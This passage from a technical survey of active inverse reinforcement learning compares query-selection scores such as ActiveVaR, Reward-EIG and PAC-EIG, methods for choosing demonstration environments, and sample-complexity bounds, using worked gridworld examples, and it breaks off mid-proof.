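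In their table-setting experiment, a robot had to learn to put a vase in the centre of a cluttered table, or a spoon in a bowl. For each query, it generated 50 random arrangements of the other objects and asked for a demonstration in the one with the highest value-at-risk, measured as the distance between its own placement and the best placements under the sampled rewards. Over 100 trials, these queries led to smaller errors than random ones, and the 0.95 bound stayed above the worst actual error while tightening with each demonstration. The demonstrations were synthetic, so these trials don't test how well people answer such requests. The real robot was used afterwards to check the learned rewards.

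### Blaming the wrong state

Regret at a state includes losses from mistakes made in later states. Bajgar and colleagues, in their paper on PAC apprenticeship learning, object that ActiveVaR may therefore query a state that merely leads to a bad decision. Their example has two states. In s₀, one action gives a reward of 2 and the other −2, and both lead to s₁. In s₁, one action gives a reward of 10 and the other −10, and the task ends. The learner has to guess which action is which in both states.

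A wrong guess loses 4 in s₀ and 20 in s₁. Starting from s₀, the learner has a ¼ probability of guessing wrongly twice and losing 4 + 20γ. The figures below assume γ = 0.9, a reliable expert and two equally likely starting states.

| | Query s₀ | Query s₁ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95-value-at-risk before the query | 22 | 20 |
| Expected regret before the query | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Expected regret after the query | 9.5 | 1 |

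ActiveVaR chooses s₀, where the answer saves 1, although an answer at s₁ would save 9.5. (Bajgar and colleagues print expected regrets of 2 + 10γ and 10 as the scores. The true values-at-risk are exactly twice as large, so the ranking is the same.)

The objection is correct, but the loss in this example is only one badly timed question. After the answer at s₀, the value-at-risk there falls to 18, and the learner asks about s₁ next. The problem could matter more when many minor decisions come before an important one, or when the learner can ask only a few questions.

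To fix this, Bajgar and colleagues propose using immediate regret, V∗(s) − Q∗(s, π(s)), which is the value lost by taking the apprentice's action once and acting optimally afterwards. It is 4 for a wrong guess in s₀ and 20 for one in s₁, so the regret at each state reflects only the decision made there. They still consider ActiveVaR a strong method, and their experiments support this.

### Information about the reward

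For a learner meant to act well, the ideal query is the one that leaves the lowest expected regret after the answer. Bajgar and colleagues start from this criterion, which is essentially that of Cohn and colleagues, but reject it because it takes too much computation. With a continuum of possible rewards, the learner would have to run Bayesian IRL again for every hypothetical demonstration from every candidate state, then plan and evaluate a new policy each time. They instead use expected information gain, the amount by which a demonstration is expected to reduce uncertainty about some chosen quantity.

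If that quantity is the reward, the score is called Reward-EIG. For a demonstration τ starting at s₀, it is

Reward-EIG(s₀) = E_r [ E_τ|r [ log p(τ | r, s₀) − log p(τ | s₀) ] ]

The learner assumes that r is the true reward, predicts the demonstration the expert would give, and compares its probability under r with its probability under the whole posterior. If all plausible rewards lead to the same behaviour, the two probabilities are equal and the score is zero.

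Information gain is symmetric, so how much the demonstration would change the learner's beliefs about the reward equals how much knowing the reward would change its prediction of the demonstration. Calculating the change in the prediction takes less computation, because it uses only the posterior samples the learner already has. Cui and Niekum instead calculated the change in beliefs, which meant generating a new set of posterior samples for each hypothetical label. Their method did choose good questions, and in a 5×5 example, four queries reduced the policy's loss from 60% to zero.

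For a query about a single action, Reward-EIG is the entropy of the predicted answer minus the average entropy that would remain if the learner knew the reward. If the jail again has four moves, the mud world with penalties of 0 and 4 and β = 1 gives the following scores.

| Cell | Entropy of the answer, bits | Entropy if the reward were known, bits | Reward-EIG, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0.997 | 0.530 | 0.467 |
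| B | 1.261 | 1.026 | 0.235 |
| C | 0.558 | 0.558 | 0 |
| J (jail) | 2.000 | 2.000 | 0 |

The subtraction removes the randomness of the expert, which is all that the jail has to offer.

### Information about the apprentice's mistakes

Knowing the reward more precisely doesn't always improve the policy. PAC-EIG, the other score that Bajgar and colleagues propose, instead measures information about whether the apprentice's actions are right. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", which means that the apprentice's regret is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

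For each state s and each alternative action a, the learner considers how much better a would be than the apprentice's action:

R(s,a) = max{ 0, Q∗(s,a) − Q∗(s, π(s)) }

The result falls into one of three categories. The apprentice's action is "correct" relative to a if R is zero, "approximately correct" if R is positive but below ε(1 − γ), and "not correct" otherwise. The threshold includes the factor 1 − γ because small losses add up. With γ = 0.9, losing 0.01 at every step gives a total loss of 0.1. PAC-EIG is the expected information that a demonstration gives about the full set of categories, E.

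The learner needs to measure regret against each action separately. Suppose the apprentice's action has a reward of 0, and of two alternatives one has a reward of 50 and the other −100, but the learner doesn't know which. Choosing between them at random would give −25 on average, so the apprentice stays with 0. Its total regret is certain to be 50, so a learner that scored questions by what they would reveal about total regret would never ask. But the regret relative to each alternative could be 50 or 0, and the answer would show which.

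To estimate PAC-EIG, the learner

1. draws M sets of Q-values from its posterior
2. works out the categories E for each set, and groups the sets that have the same categories throughout
3. simulates an expert demonstration from s₀ for each set of Q-values
4. averages log p(τ | E) − log p(τ) over the simulations, where the probability of an action given E is its average over the group.

In this example, the penalty for mud is equally likely to be 0, 2, 4 or 6, and β = 1. The apprentice goes up from S, which is correct if the penalty is 2, 4 or 6 but loses 1.71 in reward if it is 0. An answer at S carries 0.39 bits of information about the reward, of which 0.27 bits concern whether going up is a mistake. The other 0.12 bits help distinguish between penalties of 2, 4 and 6, so they count towards Reward-EIG but not PAC-EIG.

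PAC-EIG also comes with a proof that a learner using it will reach the PAC condition, which the earlier methods for noisy experts lack. But it accounts only coarsely for the size of a mistake. With the tolerance of 0.01 per state that Bajgar and colleagues used, a mistake that loses 0.02 and one that loses 38 both count as "not correct", although the difference would matter for a learner that can ask only five questions.

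The apprentice also visits some states more often than others. The weighted version, νPAC-EIG, multiplies each R(s,a) by the apprentice's expected discounted number of visits to s and keeps the same thresholds. This should direct questions to the states that matter when the apprentice begins from its actual starting points.

Whether weighting stops the learner from asking about rarely visited states depends on how "correct" is defined, and the paper gives two definitions. In the main one, "correct" means a regret of exactly zero. Weighting can shrink the regret from a mistake in a rarely visited state, but not to zero, so the state remains "approximately correct" and the learner still has reason to ask about it. An appendix instead puts the category boundaries at half the tolerance and the full tolerance. Small weighted losses then fall in the same category as zeros, and the learner can ignore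 them.

### Asking for whole demonstrations

Both scores apply to demonstrations of any length, because τ can be one action or many. In their earlier workshop paper, Bajgar and colleagues first tried the information score on the reward with whole trajectories. The learner drew 20 rewards, simulated two demonstrations for each from every possible start, and multiplied the action probabilities along each demonstration to obtain its probability under every reward. Since this uses the probability of the whole demonstration, information that two states share counts only once. (The PAC-EIG estimate is less exact here, because it treats the actions as independent once E is known, although the rewards within a group may still differ.)

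Dividing simulations evenly among the starting states wastes computation on states that are clearly uninformative. Bajgar and colleagues instead treated each simulated demonstration as a noisy measurement of its starting state's score, and ran further simulations from the state with the highest optimistic estimate, the mean plus three standard deviations. This matched the accuracy of even allocation with about half the simulations, and added less than 10% to the computation time for the same number of simulations.

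In both gridworlds, the information score led to lower posterior entropy and a better apprentice than random starts or the two entropy baselines. One trajectory was generally much more informative than one label, but this advantage mostly disappeared in the structured grid, where a single action from the right state gave nearly all the information. The same number of labels on individually chosen states gave more information than trajectories, because the expert's path also passes through states that add little new information. The better choice depends on how much effort a trajectory takes compared with a label.

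### When acting well and knowing the reward need different questions

The PAC paper compared the methods on two larger random grids, with one action label per query. Each cell had a random reward, one move in ten did not go as intended, and the results are averages over 16 random instances.

On the 10×10 grid, the task could begin in only two cells. The νPAC-EIG learner reached zero true regret by about step 50, and by then its policy also met the PAC condition with ε = δ = 0.1. ActiveVaR was competitive with Reward-EIG at reducing uncertainty about the reward, but both were well behind νPAC-EIG on regret. On the 8×8 grid, where the task could begin anywhere, ActiveVaR roughly matched both information scores, and all three beat the other methods.

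Plain PAC-EIG did no better than ActiveVaR or Reward-EIG on the 10×10 grid, possibly because of the Monte Carlo estimate. The grid has 100 states with four alternative actions each, so each posterior sample has 400 categories, and Bajgar and colleagues kept about 500 samples. Early on, hardly any two samples are likely to agree on all 400. Each sample then forms its own group, and the PAC-EIG estimate becomes the same as the Reward-EIG estimate. Weighting by visits can restore the groups if small weighted losses count as correct.

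The large advantage of νPAC-EIG over ActiveVaR on the 10×10 grid is therefore evidence that it helps to account for where the apprentice goes, but not yet that measuring information is better than measuring risk. νPAC-EIG used the two known starting cells, and ActiveVaR did not. A fairer comparison would be with value-at-risk applied to immediate regret and weighted by visits, which Bajgar and colleagues did not test.

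The two grids show when the two goals of active IRL, learning the reward and learning to act well, require different questions. If the task can begin in any cell, almost every cell's reward affects some decision the apprentice will face, so both goals require much the same questions. With two starting cells, most of the rewards are irrelevant to the apprentice, but a learner trying to recover the reward will still ask about them.

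The goals can also differ within a single state. If the learner has narrowed the penalty for mud to either 4 or 6, PAC-EIG is zero in every cell, because the apprentice's actions are right in both cases. Reward-EIG at S is still 0.025 bits. One bit of uncertainty about the penalty remains, so at that rate the learner needs at least 40 more answers to come close to certainty.

Those 40 answers would be wasted on a learner that only walks from S to G in this grid. They may be worth requesting if the goal is to study the reward itself, or if the learner will later have to act somewhere else. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) want the reward so that the learner can act somewhere else.

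## Choosing the environment in which the expert demonstrates

Demonstrations in an environment with a different layout or different dynamics can distinguish rewards that differ only by potential shaping. These rewards produce identical behaviour in the original environment, so better queries there can't give a learner all the information it needs to use a reward elsewhere.

### The door or the room

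Take a maze with two doors and two rooms. The expert picks a door, enters the room behind it and leaves by the only exit, which ends the trip. In the straight maze, the left door leads to room X and the right door to room Y. In the crossed maze, the left door leads to Y and the right door to X. There are two candidate rewards:

| | Left door | Right door | Exit from X | Exit from Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
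| Room reward | 0 | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Door reward | 5.4 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

With γ = 0.9, going right in the straight maze is worth 9 and going left is worth 5.4 under both rewards. A Boltzmann-rational expert with β = 1 goes right on 97.3% of trips either way. (The door reward is the room reward plus potential shaping, with Φ = 6 in X and 10 in Y.)

The shaping cancels out only when each door leads to the room it was matched to. In the crossed maze, an expert with the room reward goes right on 2.7% of trips, while an expert with the door reward still goes right on 97.3%. Observing a single trip there raises the learner's confidence about which reward the expert has from 50% to 97%.

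Let D be how much more reward the right door gives than the left, and E how much more room Y gives than room X. Going right is worth D + 0.9E more than going left in the straight maze, and D − 0.9E more in the crossed one. Each maze reveals one combination, and together they determine both D and E. Villin and colleagues cite earlier proofs that two sufficiently different environments can be enough to recover a reward up to a constant, if the learner knows the expert's policy in each. Those proofs don't cover how to choose the environments when demonstrations are scarce.

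### Repeated tasks

Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study an expert who faces many tasks. The expert's reward in each task is θ + R, where R is known and specific to the task, and θ is unknown and reflects motives that are the same in every task. For a self-driving car, R might reward parallel parking, while θ penalises boxing in the neighbours. Amin and colleagues prove that two versions of θ lead to the same optimal behaviour in every possible task only if they differ by a constant. The learner can therefore set θ to 0 in one reference state and try to learn its values in the others.

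If the learner picks the tasks, it can use binary search. It builds an environment in which the expert can, from every state, either stay there forever or move to the reference state, where the reward is 0. The expert stays in state s if θ(s) + R(s) is positive and leaves if it is negative. Suppose θ(s) is 0.3 and the learner knows only that it lies between −1 and 1.

1. With R(s) = 0 the expert stays, so θ(s) is at least 0.
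2. With R(s) = −0.5 the expert leaves, so θ(s) is at most 0.5.
3. With R(s) = −0.25 the expert stays, so θ(s) is between 0.25 and 0.5.

Each task halves the interval for every state at once, so the learner needs O(log(1/ε)) demonstrations to find θ to within ε. Seven are enough for an accuracy of 0.01, however many states there are. Amin and colleagues note that a slightly longer proof covers the case where the learner changes only the environment.

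This count understates how much the expert must provide, because each "demonstration" here reveals what the expert does in every state. With 100 states, seven demonstrations amount to 693 single answers. The expert must also never err, but binary search moves towards nearly tied choices, where a Boltzmann-rational expert answers almost at random.

If an adversary picks the tasks, the learner proposes a policy for each one, and the expert demonstrates only when the policy loses more than ε. The learner keeps an ellipsoid around the rewards that are still possible and acts on the reward at its centre. Each mistake shows that the central reward ranked two behaviours the wrong way round. The learner discards the half of the ellipsoid on the wrong side of a cut through the centre, then fits the smallest ellipsoid around what remains. With d unknown parameters, this limits the total number of mistakes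 to

2d(d + 1) log(4√d / ε) = O(d² log(d/ε))

For seven states (six unknowns) and ε = 0.01, the learner makes at most 578 mistakes. No algorithm can do better than order d log(1/ε) in the worst case. The adversary can ask about one parameter at a time, always at the midpoint of the learner's uncertainty, so the learner is wrong half the time.

The adversary can also prevent the learner from ever identifying θ by always setting the same task. The learner then makes no more mistakes, however, because it can copy the one demonstration it has.

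The bound is much worse when the expert shows single trajectories, growing with d²/ε² up to logarithmic factors. In this version the expert takes over at the state where the learner went wrong, because a new run from the start might never reach that state.

### Picking the maze where the learner would do worst

Few people can construct arbitrary tasks, but many can move an obstacle. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose from a set of environments that share states, actions and reward but differ in their transitions. It picks the environment T with the highest value of

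min_π E_R [ V∗(R,T) − V^π(R,T) ]

where the average runs over the posterior. This is the expected regret in T of the optimal policy for the mean reward.

In the mud world, suppose the penalty for mud is equally likely to be 4 or 40, with a mean of 22.

| Layout | Learner's policy | Regret if 4 | Regret if 40 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Go around | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B walled off | Stay out of the mud | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
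| B and the mud walled off | No route to the goal | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The learner asks for a demonstration with B walled off, where the penalty determines whether the expert wades. If the highest score in the set is zero, the mean reward gives an optimal policy in every available environment, so the learner can stop.

Kleine Buening and colleagues tested this in a maze with lava and three goals, where the expert always heads for the nearest goal. In a fixed maze, the learner found only that goal. When the learner could place obstacles, it used them to make the expert visit a goal the learner didn't yet know about, and it located all three after three mazes with two demonstrations each. Placing obstacles at random did not reveal all three goals, even after eight layouts in one version of the maze.

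For larger problems, they replaced the posterior with a few reward estimates, one from each environment seen so far. Each method received 50 expert trajectories, and the table gives average scores in environments where no expert had given demonstrations. A score of 0 corresponds to random behaviour and 100 to expert level.

| Task | Chosen environments | Random environments | One environment | Behaviour cloning |
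|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 71 | 53 | 52 | 22 |
| Hopper (simulated robot) | 52 | 56 | 34 | −6 |
| HalfCheetah (simulated robot) | 35 | 40 | 16 | −14 |
| Swimmer (simulated robot) | 69 | 53 | 44 | 130 |

In Hopper and HalfCheetah, the gain came from using several environments, and choosing them carefully added no measurable benefit. Careful choice helped in the maze and in Swimmer, although in Swimmer directly copying the expert's actions beat every method that learned a reward, because those actions kept working when the physics changed. These results are moderate evidence for choosing environments and rather stronger evidence for varying them. The method is also slow, taking half a day to a day for five rounds on one machine, and the number of policies it must train grows with the square of the number of rounds.

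### Curvature as information

Villin and colleagues replace the regret score with a direct measure of what each environment can reveal. The reward is a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights θ, and the learner aims to minimise its largest regret over a finite set of environments. The expert resembles the Boltzmann-rational one, but maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness. It chooses actions by the same exponential formula, with η in place of β and Q-values that include future bonuses.

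Let V_P(θ) be the optimal value in environment P when the weights are θ. Its slope gives the features the expert collects on average. Its curvature, the matrix of second derivatives H_P(θ), measures how fast the expert's behaviour changes as the weights change. If V_P has no curvature in some direction, the expert behaves the same however far the weights move in that direction, so no demonstration in P can provide information about the weights in that direction. In the straight maze, this happens when D rises and 0.9E falls by the same amount.

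For a choice between two actions, the curvature with respect to the lead is ηp(1 − p), where p is the probability of one of them. With η = 1, it is 0.026 at a lead of 3.6 and 0.25 at an exact tie. Each answer at a tie is unreliable, but such answers reveal the size of the lead about ten times as fast as answers at a lead of 3.6, because a small change in reward shifts the expert's choices most when the actions are tied.

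The learner adds up the curvature of every environment it has used, once for each round, to get the accumulated information H_k. It then scores each environment by

g_k(P) = max over v of (vᵀ H_P v) / (vᵀ H_k v)

where v ranges over the directions that at least one available environment can reveal. The score is high if P is informative in some direction that earlier demonstrations have neglected. After nine rounds in the straight maze and one in the crossed maze, the scores are 1/9 and 1, so the learner asks for the crossed maze. (The experiments use a variant that counts all directions rather than only the most neglected one.)

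The curvature depends on the true weights, which the learner doesn't know, and a poor estimate could lead it to choose the wrong environments. The algorithm therefore starts with a round-robin warm-up, in which the expert demonstrates in each environment in turn. Once the learner has enough information about the least-explored direction, it chooses the environment with the highest estimated score.

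Scoring takes little extra computation because it reuses policies the learner has already computed, whereas the regret score of Kleine Buening and colleagues requires new planning for every past reward estimate in every candidate environment.

### A bound without the number of environments

After n rounds with m demonstrations each, Villin and colleagues prove that the regret in every available environment is, with high probability and up to logarithmic factors, at most of order

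d∗ d_U / (nm)

Here d_U is the number of independent directions that the environments can together reveal, and d∗ is a related quantity that grows when transitions are noisy. Doubling the demonstrations roughly halves the bound. The number of environments doesn't appear in the bound, so adding a thousand redundant mazes would not weaken the guarantee after the warm-up. For round-robin, the same analysis gives d∗|𝒫|/(nm), where |𝒫| is the number of environments. The bound assumes that the warm-up takes at most half the rounds and that m is not too large.

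The regret bound for an environment outside the set has an extra term for directions that matter there but no available environment reveals. More demonstrations can't reduce this term. For example, a learner that can watch the expert only in the straight maze could still pick the wrong door in the crossed maze, however many demonstrations it sees.

The warm-up gets longer as environments are added, and the theory requires it to last far longer than the 100 rounds the experiments ran. The experiments used trips of 100 steps and one demonstration per round. With those settings, the condition for ending the warm-up can't hold before about ten million rounds, even if only one direction of the reward were unknown.

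The experiments also fall outside the range where the bound favours active choice (|𝒫| > d_U). In one set of tests, the 10 environments could reveal at least 80 of the 100 reward weights. The experimental results are therefore separate evidence from the guarantee, and a better guide to practice.

### When choosing helped

Villin and colleagues averaged all their results over 20 random seeds. In random MDPs with 20 states and 5 actions, they controlled how much the 10 available environments differed. When all 10 were equivalent, choosing between them gave no benefit, and even behaviour cloning performed as well as the other methods. When every pair differed by a similar amount, the active learner chose environments almost in rotation. It gained most when the differences were uneven, and it then concentrated on environments whose rewards transferred well to the others and on the one least like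 the rest.

After 100 demonstrations, they tested each method in 1,000 new environments. The figures are worst-case regret multiplied by 100.

| Method | Evenly different training set | Unevenly different training set |
|---|---|---|
| Active, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active after warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Environment design (regret score) | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Round-robin | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
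| Behaviour cloning | 15.05 | 20.01 |

With the uneven set, round-robin was barely better than cloning from a single environment, so variety alone did not produce a reward that transferred.

The largest saving came in a set of 100 random mazes with 49 cells and three goals of unknown value. Without a warm-up, the active learner needed 20 trajectories to match round-robin's result with 100. When a third of the budget went to a warm-up, the active learner took about 60 trajectories to catch up with the version that had none. This test suits active choice because round-robin uses each maze exactly once in 100 rounds, and many of the mazes are redundant. Skipping the warm-up worked better here and on the uneven sets, although the proof depends on having one. Villin and colleagues suggest that the active rule may cover neglected directions early on even without a warm-up.

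The active learner often chose mazes in which the expert couldn't reach any goal. If such a maze is otherwise open, the expert in this model wanders evenly, which shows that no cell it can reach has a higher reward than the others. Kleine Buening and colleagues had dismissed unsolvable mazes as uninformative, which is true if walls trap the expert at the start. The inference from wandering depends heavily on the model of the expert. A person in a maze with no way out might stand still, and the learner would conclude that the cell was worth staying in.

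The method also assumes that the learner knows η, the expert's reliability. If the true value differs from the assumed one, the demonstrations look like those of an expert whose rewards are all multiplied by the ratio of the two values. For small mismatches, the added regret grows with the square of the relative error, and further demonstrations don't remove it. The theory doesn't cover an expert who never errs.

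All these tests used small tabular environments that could be solved exactly, and the learner had to compute a separate optimal policy for each environment. For larger problems, Villin and colleagues propose representing the reward with a neural network and computing the curvature only for the weights of its last layer, but they leave this to future work.

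## How many expert answers reward inference needs

A learner that can ask a perfect expert about any state needs at most one answer per state to act optimally, as Bajgar and colleagues point out. In an 8×8 grid, that is at most 64 answers. The learner can manage with fewer if it knows in advance that only certain rewards are possible. It needs more if the expert makes mistakes, and it also needs other data if it doesn't know where actions lead. Several papers prove bounds for these cases, but some count expert answers and others count observed transitions.

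### Halving the list of candidates

Melo and Lopes developed generalized binary search for IRL (GBS-IRL) as a successor to the 2009 entropy method. It uses a finite list of candidate rewards and queries the expert at the state that divides them most evenly.

Suppose a corridor has nine cells in a row, with a hidden exit on the border between two neighbouring cells. Crossing that border pays 10 and ends the trip. There are eight borders and therefore eight candidate rewards. From any cell, the expert moves left or right towards the exit. The learner scores each state by

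W(s) = max_a [ weight of the candidates for which a is best − weight of the others ]

and asks where W is lowest. With equal weights, the scores are as follows.

| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exits to the left | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| W | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |

The learner asks at cell 5. If a perfect expert answers "right", the learner can rule out the four exits on the left. It then asks at cell 7, which halves the remaining four, and identifies the exit from a third answer. A question at cell 1 would have been wasted, because the expert goes right from there wherever the exit is.

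If the expert sometimes errs, an answer can change the probability of each exit but can't rule any out. For example, if the learner assumes an error rate of 25% and the expert answers "right" at cell 5, the probability of each exit on the right rises from 12.5% to 18.75%, and the probability of each exit on the left falls to 6.25%.

Once one exit has most of the weight, no cell divides the candidates well. The learner then looks for two neighbouring cells where it confidently expects opposite answers, and asks about one of them at random. The expert would move in different directions from these cells only if the exit were between them, so the question tests the leading candidate.

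Melo and Lopes prove that after t answers, the probability of settling on the wrong candidate is at most N(1 − λ)^t, where N is the number of candidates. The learner is therefore right with probability 1 − δ after

(1/λ) log(N/δ)

answers. The rate λ depends on the expert's errors and on how well the states divide the candidates. In the corridor it equals κ/4. With two actions, a true error rate of q and an assumed error rate of q̂,

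κ = (1 − 2q̂) · [ (1 − q)/(1 − q̂) − q/q̂ ]

If the expert errs 10% of the time and the learner assumes 25%, then κ = 0.4 and λ = 0.1. At 95% confidence, the bound is 51 answers for eight possible exits and 93 answers for 500 exits.

The theorem has four conditions:

- The true reward must be on the list.
- Each candidate must have exactly one best action in every state. With ties, λ can be zero. Melo and Lopes then offer a weaker guarantee, which covers finding at least one optimal action per state.
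- It must be possible to get from any state to any other by steps across which only one candidate changes its best action, as in the corridor.
- The learner must overestimate the expert's error rate. If q̂ = q, the formula gives κ = 0 and the bound is infinite. This looks like a limitation of the proof, because a learner with an accurate model of the expert has no obvious reason to learn slowly.

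The third condition fails if the learner considers every possible reward. Melo and Lopes note that any policy is then optimal for some reward, and the learner can't use an answer in one state to infer the best action in another. It has to ask about every state, and choosing the order carefully barely reduces the number of questions. Binary search therefore needs fewer questions only because of what the learner knows before asking any.

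In the experiments, the list of candidates held 500 random rewards, always including the true one, and the simulated expert erred 10% of the time. The learner identified the true reward after about 10 answers in a driving task with 16,875 states, and after about 20 in a 900-cell grid with trap rooms. Melo and Lopes suggest that the grid's sparse rewards gave many candidates similar policies. Their method performed about as well as imitation query-by-committee in the large tasks and somewhat better in random MDPs with 10 actions.

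These results are good evidence that the number of states matters little when the list of candidate rewards is short. Nine yes-or-no answers can distinguish 512 candidates. But in practice the list may not contain the true reward. The experiments also don't test the theorem, because several actions could tie and the learner used the true error rate.

### Bounds that count transitions

*A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2021) gives the first lower bound for IRL, on the order of n log n samples for n states. The samples are observed transitions. The bound does not apply to the number of questions to the expert, because the learner already has the expert's whole policy.

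Komanduru and Honorio construct a problem in which the expert always takes the first of two actions, which leads to every state with equal probability. The learner must find a reward for which that action is strictly best, but it doesn't know where the second action leads. There are n possible versions of the second action. A reward that works for one version fails for all the others, yet their transition probabilities are so similar that the learner needs many observations to distinguish them. With 64 states, any method fails at least half the time if it has 26 samples or fewer.

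The bound is also higher when the expert's action beats the alternatives by a smaller margin. With seven states and a margin of about 0.003, it is roughly 370 samples. The two researchers tested five IRL methods in this setting, and all five failed more than half the time when the number of samples was near or below the bound. *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), an earlier paper by the same researchers, shows that a method of theirs needs at most on the order of n² log(nk) samples for k actions. The number of samples that the best possible method needs is therefore known to within a factor of about n.

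Later work asks the learner for every reward that fits the expert's behaviour. A reward is feasible if the expert's policy is optimal for it. Lindner, Krause and Ramponi (2022), in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the feasible set for tasks with a fixed number of steps. In the discounted notation used so far, every feasible reward has the form

r(s,a) = V(s) − γ E[V(s′)] − G(s,a)

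where V can be any function of the state, and G is zero for the actions the expert takes and any non-negative number for the rest. (Lindner and colleagues print a plus sign before the expected value, but the definition of the Q-value requires a minus.) The free choice of V accounts for potential shaping, and the free choice of G for how bad the rejected actions are.

In the mud world, suppose a perfect expert goes around the mud. With V(S) = 7.29 and V(M) = 10, the reward for stepping from S into the mud is 7.29 − 9 − G, or −1.71 − G, so the feasible set includes every penalty of 1.71 or more. If the learner knows the dynamics and the expert has answered once in every state, more questions can't shrink this set unless the expert switches between tied actions.

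If the learner has to estimate the dynamics, the term E[V(s′)] becomes uncertain. *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards* (Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues, 2021) divides the error in the reward into two parts, one from mistakes about the expert's policy and one from mistakes about the transitions. Lindner and colleagues extend this result. The 2021 method, TRAVEL, can request a sample of any action in any state and aims to recover a reward that works in a known target environment. Lindner and colleagues report that TRAVEL's bound grows with |S||A| and (1 − γ)⁻⁴.

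Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023) prove lower bounds on the number of samples in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* using pairs of almost identical environments. In one pair, the transition probabilities of one action differ by a small shift ε′, so some reward that is feasible in one environment is at least ε′(H − h) away from every feasible reward in the other, where H is the length of the task and h is the current step. A learner that must recover the set of feasible rewards accurately has to distinguish the two environments, which takes on the order of 1/ε′² samples.

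*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) borrows most of its proof from this work and arrives at a lower bound of order

|S|²|A| / (ε²(1 − γ)²)

With 64 states, four actions, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, this is about 160 million samples, ignoring constant factors. A perfect expert still needs to give only 64 answers, one per state. The number of states is squared because the learner must estimate, for every action in every state, the probabilities of reaching many possible next states.

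### Walking to the question

Lindner and colleagues study a learner that can request a sample from a state only by going there. It starts every episode in the same state and doesn't know the transitions. In one of their illustrations, several paths lead to different objects, including a carrot and a treasure. The expert may recommend the path to the carrot because the treasure is too hard to reach, so the learner must explore the paths before it can infer which object the expert prefers.

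Their algorithm, AceIRL, repeats these steps:

1. Plan a policy that leads to the parts of the environment where the reward is most uncertain.
2. Follow it for a set number of episodes, recording the transitions and the expert's action in each state.
3. Update the estimates of the transitions and the expert's policy, and narrow the confidence intervals.
4. Stop once the possible error at the starting state is small enough.

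The confidence interval for the reward of action a in state s at step h has the width

C(s,a) = (H − h) R_max · min{ 1, 2√(2ℓ/n) }

where R_max is the largest possible reward, n is the number of times the learner has tried the action there at that step, and ℓ = log(24|S||A|Hn²/δ). The interval is very cautious. With 64 states, four actions, 10 steps and δ = 0.1, it doesn't begin to narrow until the learner has tried the same action in the same state and at the same step 191 times.

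An error in one state can affect the value of earlier states, so the learner adds up the uncertainty along each route:

E_h(s,a) = min{ (H − h) R_max, C(s,a) + Σ_s′ P̂(s′|s,a) max_a′ E_h+1(s′,a′) }

This is an ordinary planning problem with uncertainty in place of reward. The simpler variant, AceIRL Greedy, solves it and follows the route with the most uncertainty.

The full version predicts how far the intervals will shrink during the coming episodes and chooses the policy expected to leave the least uncertainty afterwards. It also ignores uncertainty about policies that are clearly worse than the best one under its current estimates. The resulting problem is convex, so standard methods can solve it.

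Both variants need at most on the order of

H⁵ R_max² |S||A| / ε²

samples, apart from logarithmic factors. The bound is the same for a learner that can sample every state and action uniformly without walking. The full version can have a smaller bound if the best action is clearly better than the others. With H = 10, R_max = 1 and the same grid, the general bound is about 2.6 billion at ε = 0.1. It has one factor of |S| fewer than the 2024 lower bound, but the two aren't directly comparable. AceIRL's guarantee concerns values at the starting state, and the lower bound concerns the rewards themselves.

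Lindner and colleagues counted the samples each method needed to bring normalised regret below 0.4, where 0 is the optimal policy and 1 is the worst possible one, and averaged the counts over 50 runs. In the first two environments, TRAVEL and both AceIRL variants updated their plans every 50 episodes.

| Environment | Uniform sampling, any state | TRAVEL, any state | Random exploration | AceIRL Greedy | Full AceIRL |
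|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Paths | 1,900 | 1,560 | 17,840 | 24,180 | 10,780 |
| Double Chain | 1,980 | 1,120 | 23,640 | 16,240 | 11,580 |
| Chain | 78 | 76 | 161 | 153 | 142 |
| Gridworld | 43 | 35 | 45 | 46 | 48 |
| Random MDPs | 22 | 27 | 22 | 23 | 21 |

In Four Paths and Double Chain, learning took nearly six times as many samples when the agent had to walk to states as it did with uniform sampling, even though the worst-case bounds are equal. Full AceIRL clearly beat random exploration there, but it had little or no advantage in the gridworld and the random MDPs. Its lead also depended on frequent updates. With 200 episodes between updates in Four Paths, it needed 16,160 samples, and the greedy variant needed 52,000.

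These counts overstate the expert's work. AceIRL records an expert action at every step, but the simulated expert always gave the same answer in the same situation, so the learner could have asked once per situation and observed the transitions without help afterwards.

### Why a learner using PAC-EIG cannot stall

None of the transition-counting bounds covers an expert who makes Boltzmann-rational errors. Bajgar and colleagues prove a bound for such an expert, provided the learner knows the dynamics and chooses its questions by PAC-EIG, the score for information about the apprentice's mistakes. They argue that some state always offers a minimum amount of information until the apprentice is good enough, and that the learner's total uncertainty is finite.

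The minimum follows in five steps.

1. If no policy meets the PAC condition, the apprentice has a probability of more than δ of losing ε or more.
2. A total loss of ε requires a loss of at least (1 − γ)ε from a single action somewhere. The state may differ from one reward to another, but there are only |S| states, so at least one carries this risk with probability δ/|S| or more.
3. In that state, one of the |A| − 1 alternative actions, a′, must be better than the apprentice's action by this margin with probability at least δ/(|S|(|A| − 1)).
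4. The apprentice takes the action most likely to be best, so it is right with probability at least 1/|A|.
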